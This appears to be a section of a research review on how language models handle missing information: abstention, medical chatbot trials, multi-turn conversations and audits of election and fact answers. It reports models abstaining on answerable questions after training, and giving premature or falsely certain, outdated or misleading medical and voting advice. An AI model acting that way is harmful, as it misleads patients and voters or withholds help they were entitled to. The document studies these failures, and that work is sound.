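Another approach leaves the model as it is and adds a program that stops it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, drew up a list of 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that are common in models' reasoning about incomplete problems. Every 250 tokens, their program calculates

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{number of listed phrases so far}}{\text{number of tokens so far}}$$

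and stops the model if the density is too high. To set the limit, they run the model on complete problems, record the highest density in each piece of reasoning, and choose a value that about 95% of them never exceed. The limit then wrongly stops about 5% of complete problems, provided that later problems resemble the ones used to set it. Nobody has to predict how users will leave things out.

The experiment tested 12 reasoning models on four sets of mathematics problems. Without the program, the models abstained on 0.5% to 9% of the incomplete problems. The program stopped them on 49% to 75% of the incomplete problems and 3% to 6% of the complete ones. So the models' writing often contained enough evidence that something was wrong, which fits the detection-to-abstention gap.

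Probes of the models' internal states did less well on unfamiliar problems. With Qwen3-14B, a probe wrongly stopped about 40% of the complete problems in two sets that differed from its training data, compared with 6% for the phrase counter. Any system that reads internal signals, including the policy built on the commit-abstain circuit, may have the same weakness.

The phrase counter cannot act on reasoning shorter than 250 tokens, so it would probably never interrupt a quick reply about a dog's dose. It also works only if the model's written reasoning includes expressions of doubt. Once it stops the model, someone still has to decide whether the system should abstain or ask for information, and what it should ask for.

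The same study tested two instructions, one to answer only if confident and one to criticise unreasonable problems. Both barely changed abstention on three of the four sets. Gu and colleagues got much larger gains by telling models to check whether all the necessary information was there. The models and tests differ, but the wording may matter too, since only Gu and colleagues told models to look for missing facts.

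### Over-abstention and transfer

Training can also make abstention worse. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, tested models on AbstentionBench before and after reinforcement learning on ordinary mathematics problems, which rewarded only correct answers in the right format. Recall on the unanswerable questions fell at every model size, by 2 to 4 percentage points for three Qwen3 models and by 17 points for a small Llama model. This supports the view that rewarding only correct answers encourages models to give answers they can't support, although the effect was modest in the Qwen3 models. AbstentionBench's comparison of training stages suggested the same.

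Adding unanswerable problems to the training data led to over-abstention. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 23,000 unanswerable and 57,000 answerable mathematics problems before the same reinforcement learning. The model abstained more on AbstentionBench, but it correctly answered only 77% of the answerable questions there, compared with 85% for a model trained by the researchers' own method, without examples of abstention. When the prompt described when to abstain, the figures were 68% for the first model and 84% for the second.

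The method first trains a model to decide which of two written solutions to the same problem is more trustworthy. This limited the damage from the later mathematics training. Recall changed by less than 2 points in the Qwen3 models and fell by 7 points in the Llama model. The 14-billion-parameter version still abstained on only 52% of unanswerable questions when it was not instructed to abstain.

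Li and colleagues argue that rewards for abstaining mostly teach a model to abstain when the prompt mentions it. After such training, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on 72% of unanswerable questions with an instruction about abstaining and 48% without one. But the instruction made about as much difference in the base model, which abstained on 60% with it and 37% without it. Training raised abstention by a similar amount with or without the instruction.

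It is less certain that models can apply this training to new kinds of missing information. Researchers usually make under-specified questions by deleting a fact from a mathematics or logic problem, which leaves a more obvious gap than a patient does by omitting a symptom they didn't think worth mentioning. Gu and colleagues also tested models on medical questions, but their main figures are averages over all five test sets, so they don't show how well training on mathematics carried over to medicine.

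Li and colleagues tested transfer more directly, with 458 questions accompanied by search results that sometimes disagreed. None of their 4-billion-parameter models had trained on such material. When the sources conflicted and the right response was to abstain, the base model abstained 42% of the time. Ordinary mathematics training lowered this to 32%, and further training that rewarded abstaining on a different kind of question raised it to 39%. The model trained to compare solutions reached 35%. The base model did best partly because it abstained more often in general, including on questions it could have answered.

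## Conversations in which people leave things out, and audits of public chatbots

Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so a chatbot that advises them has to ask.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. The Oxford Internet Institute says the 1,298 participants were selected to reflect the UK's adult population. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is always out of breath. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any other source, usually Google.

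| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure, and they may have done worse at naming the condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used Google were right more than 40% of the time, and that Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, considers the difference statistically meaningful.

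The models could nearly always name the condition when they had the whole scenario, so lack of medical knowledge cannot explain the 60-point drop in the first column. It may explain many of the errors in the second column, because even with every fact available the models chose the wrong course of action in about 44% of cases. Involving people lowered that score by only another 12 points.

However, the two rows measure slightly different things. The first counts what a model named, and the second counts what a person concluded after talking to it. Some people may have rejected the right condition after a model named it.

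### Who made the mistake?

A conversation in this trial succeeded only if the participant mentioned the important facts, the model interpreted them correctly, and the participant accepted the answer. If each happened 70% of the time (an invented figure), all three would happen in $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$ of conversations. The trial's result could therefore be this poor even if each step usually succeeded.

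The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes generated misleading or false information, according to the publisher's news release on Scimex, *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a 2026 New York Times report reprinted in The Star, attributes about half of the mistakes to users who didn't enter enough information or the most relevant symptoms. If that share comes from the 30 conversations, it is only a rough estimate.

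In one conversation, a participant whose scenario described gallstones told the model about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour. The model suggested indigestion. The participant had not said where the pain was or how often it came, details that would probably have pointed to gallstones.

Two other participants had the same scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One told GPT-4o that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and it recommended the emergency room. The other mentioned a "terrible" headache but not its sudden start, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and rest in a dark room. The missing detail changed the answer, but it doesn't fully excuse the second reply. The second participant had also reported the stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which GPT-4o listed among its reasons for recommending the emergency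 room to the first.

Science News reports that some participants received a correct diagnosis and ignored it. They may have had trouble recognising that it was correct. Replies often combined good and bad advice that users struggled to tell apart, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. Someone who reads a list of four possible conditions has no obvious way to pick the right one.

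It is also debatable whether an omission is the user's error. The participant with gallstones didn't mention where the pain was, but the model didn't ask. Bean argues that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, instead of relying on users to write the perfect message. On that view, many of the omissions were also failures by the model.

### Newer models and vague first messages

The three models date from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models answer health questions much better and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. If the earlier rate was very low, the new one could still be low, and the company's figures don't show whether the questions uncover the facts that matter. The trial also used invented scenarios, and people may describe their own symptoms differently.

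In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. They wrote scripts for four imaginary patients whose first messages were vague. One patient began with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", then revealed in later messages that they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

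All three models answered the first message with home-care advice, and none asked about long-term illnesses or regular medication. In 9 of the 12 conversations across the four patients, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any question. The other three conversations were with one patient who wrote "chest hurt", and all three models responded with warning signs and questions. Handler and colleagues found a similar pattern on HealthBench, where models handled urgent cases better than cases that seemed harmless.

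Instructing the models to ask questions first reduced the 9 cases to none, and every first reply then contained at least three relevant questions. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illnesses or medication in its first reply, so the instruction did not reliably make the models ask the right questions.

Four scripted patients and one run per model are too few to estimate how often this happens. Hua and colleagues also accept that some early advice is reasonable, such as telling a vomiting patient to sip water. But a patient may read the first few paragraphs, decide they have food poisoning and close the chat before reaching any questions.

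Doctors have long known how much those questions matter. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which doctors read the referral letter and took the patient's history, then made a diagnosis that matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. They also cite a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, by Ramaswamy and colleagues. In more than half of the emergencies that needed immediate attention, ChatGPT Health advised patients to seek care within 24 to 48 hours. If friends or family in the scenario played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care.

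A system built to ask questions may do better. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and Wulczyn, 2026) describes a test of AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients about their medical history. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, then discussed its suggestions with their doctor. Supervisors watched every conversation and never had to stop one. These were real patients with their own symptoms, but the study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether AMIE improved their diagnoses. A randomised trial like Oxford's, with current chatbots, would be a better test of whether the public's results have improved.

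### Facts that arrive one at a time

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a model eventually receives every fact it needs, but over several messages. They split 600 complete tasks into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

One task begins with the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages explain that he can make 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it gets the message about melting will probably give 3 hours. The right answer is 5 hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour and he gains only 12.

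The researchers compared these conversations with two controls. In one, the model received the original task in a single message. In the other, it received all the pieces together as a list, to check whether the rewording had made the task harder. These are GPT-4o's scores on the four tasks with right or wrong answers:

| Task | Original message | All pieces in a list | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
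| Writing code | 88% | 83% | 61% |
| Querying a database | 94% | 92% | 42% |
| Choosing software commands | 96% | 97% | 65% |
| School mathematics | 94% | 92% | 68% |

Rewording made little difference, but spreading the facts over several messages lowered every score, by an average of 39% of the original score across 15 models and six tasks. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost about as much as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

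Laban and colleagues repeated each task ten times and measured unreliability as

$$U = S_{90} - S_{10},$$

where $S_{90}$ and $S_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores. A model that always scores the same has $U = 0$. With facts arriving one at a time, $U$ averaged about 50 points, more than double its value for the original message, while $S_{90}$ fell by only 16%. The models could often still do the task, but whether they did so on a given attempt depended heavily on chance.

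An early guess carried no direct penalty, because the conversation continued until the model answered correctly or the user ran out of facts. However, Laban and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on their earlier answers and gave too little weight to facts from the middle of the conversation. In a further test, the simulated user repeated all the facts in one final message. This raised GPT-4o's average on the four tasks from 59% to 77%, still well below the 91% it scored when it got the same list at the start. An early guess can therefore keep lowering accuracy even after the missing information arrives.

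Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model for a summary of everything they have told it, then paste the summary into a new chat.

Newer models have improved only a little. Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onwards and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on programming tasks. *SCB* (2026) applies the method to spoken conversation and reports that four commercial voice systems scored 5 to 25 percentage points lower when given facts in pieces than when given the same facts in a list.

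The cause of the drop is disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the necessary ability but misjudge what the user wants. Training can change the result. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples that included waiting for the facts before answering. Its score when the facts came in pieces rose from 45% to 72%, with no change to the network's design.

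### What simulated users miss

The simulated user knows every relevant fact and has them in a numbered list. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) prints the simulated user's instructions, which describe a "lazy" user who gives short answers but picks the most basic and relevant fact not yet mentioned. Real patients don't have such a list and may not know that the location of a pain matters. They may also misunderstand a question, change their minds or give up.

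More importantly, the simulated user reveals the facts even if the model never asks for them, so a model can score well without asking any questions. In the Oxford trial, a fact that a participant didn't think to mention could stay hidden unless the model asked about it. Hua and colleagues recognised this problem with their own scripts and ran 12 extra conversations in which a simulated patient answered only what the model asked. They concluded that even when instructed to ask first, the model did not reliably uncover the decisive facts.

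Simulated users also can't reject good advice as some of the Oxford participants did. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical exams nor simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with people. Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate how often models get lost in real conversations. But their test may be harsher than real life in one respect, because people often mention several facts at once. Even when the researchers used fewer, larger pieces, two models became unreliable as soon as the facts were split across two messages.

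*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses follow-up questions from real patients. GPT-5's average score fell from 75 points on the first question to 59 on the next, and GPT-4o's fell from 58 to 50. Unlike Laban and colleagues' test, this comparison doesn't hold the task constant, so the later questions may be harder.

### Why people believe a wrong answer

Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that readers supply the coherence they find in fluent text. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested a related idea, that a chatty style makes wrong answers more believable. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes their experiment for Penn State University. Liao and Sundar told 477 online participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared set and received a false answer in a highly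 or less conversational style. One answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

Participants found the false information more credible in the conversational style. The experiment also compared giving participants no way to check an answer with giving them a small warning icon, an optional button, or a button they had to click to continue. The icon alone didn't help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it.

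McVerry's account gives no effect sizes, so the difference that style made could be slight or large. The result for the optional button is hard to interpret because people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to click it. The answers were false rather than premature, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond when they get an answer without first being asked a necessary question.

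Researchers could have a chatbot tell users plainly which fact is missing, then measure whether they supply it or go elsewhere for a definite answer. If they go elsewhere, better abstention would protect fewer people than laboratory scores suggest.

### Audits of election answers

Election rules vary by state and change often, so questions about them are a good test of whether chatbots use current information. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) asked seven chatbots and AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, voters' questions. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a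 deadline.

Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one in three voting questions, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. The question named the district and the year, so the user hadn't left out anything important.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had collected some answers through Anthropic's API, a connection for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API answers with those from the website and found similar results. That would largely answer the objection, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders can't judge how similar the results were.

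The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, separated incomplete answers from outdated and inaccurate ones. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish. They collected the 2,400 responses in June, with web search switched on. For each state, 15 questions were ordinary requests for voting information and five contained misleading claims.

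In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. More than half of the flawed answers were therefore incomplete. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. In Spanish, the average fell to 55%, mostly because more answers were incomplete.

A model that gives an incomplete answer may still have the missing information. Utah asks voters to write four identifying digits on a postal ballot, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about postal voting, only 9 mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained the signature check. Much of the problem with the broader questions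 was deciding what a voter needed to know.

Other mistakes came from old information. Arizona voters have five calendar days after the 2026 election to resolve a signature mismatch, but every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the previous limit of five business days. In Pennsylvania, a 2025 court ruling held that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could not by itself invalidate a postal ballot. All six models missed this in at least one language.

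De la Fuente and colleagues also found false certainty, meaning definite answers to questions when the correct answer depended on conditions or had recently changed. One question was whether Ohio voters who had missed the deadline for changing their address could still vote. Seven of 12 answers were outdated or inaccurate, often because they oversimplified the rules about which polling place to use.

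By contrast, the models rejected 91% of the misleading claims in English and 89% in Spanish. They did best on well-known fraud claims that journalists had already investigated, and worse on less specific worries such as the security of voting machines.

An audit of this kind measures how often a product gives a poor answer, but not why. The wrong deadline in Michigan could have come from old training data, an outdated web page or a misreading of the correct page, or the model could have made it up. De la Fuente and colleagues infer possible causes from the scores. No model exceeded 70% in Arizona, which suggests to them that up-to-date information was hard to find. Scores in Ohio ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests differences between the models. These are reasonable guesses, but the models also differed in their search tools and sources.

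ISD's scores are themselves uncertain because it asked each question only once per model and language, and the same model can answer differently the next time. ISD chose states with recent changes or disputes, so its error rates may be higher than a national average. It also used an API for every model except Meta's, so Anthropic's objection to the IFPG study could apply here too.

A falling error rate can also be misleading if the system is answering fewer questions. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that around 2 February 2026, Google's AI search began replacing some written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for election questions. A list of links can't give a wrong deadline, so an audit that counts only errors would record the change as an improvement, even though fewer questions were answered.

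### Old facts and new claims

Repeating the same question every day shows how much answers vary. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, did this with 22 questions over ten weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, gives examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Some answers from Gemini and Claude gave asylum seekers' weekly allowance as £8.86, a rate that had changed in June 2025.

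Some mistakes have causes other than outdated information. Gemini calculated how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of the year by subtracting July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included arrivals on 1 August.

One of Full Fact's findings closely resembles the dog owner's question. Some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but several models answered as if one nation's rules applied everywhere. A chatbot that doesn't know where the user lives could ask, or give the rule for each nation. Full Fact's overview doesn't give percentages for these answers or for outdated ones, so it is unclear which were more common.

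Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, before and after it published articles about them. Several models repeated misinformation both times. Before publication, reliable evidence may have been scarce, and the best reply might have been that nobody had yet verified the claim. After publication, missing evidence is a less likely explanation for the errors, but a chatbot's search tool may still have missed the article. Researchers could test for this by giving the model the article and asking again.
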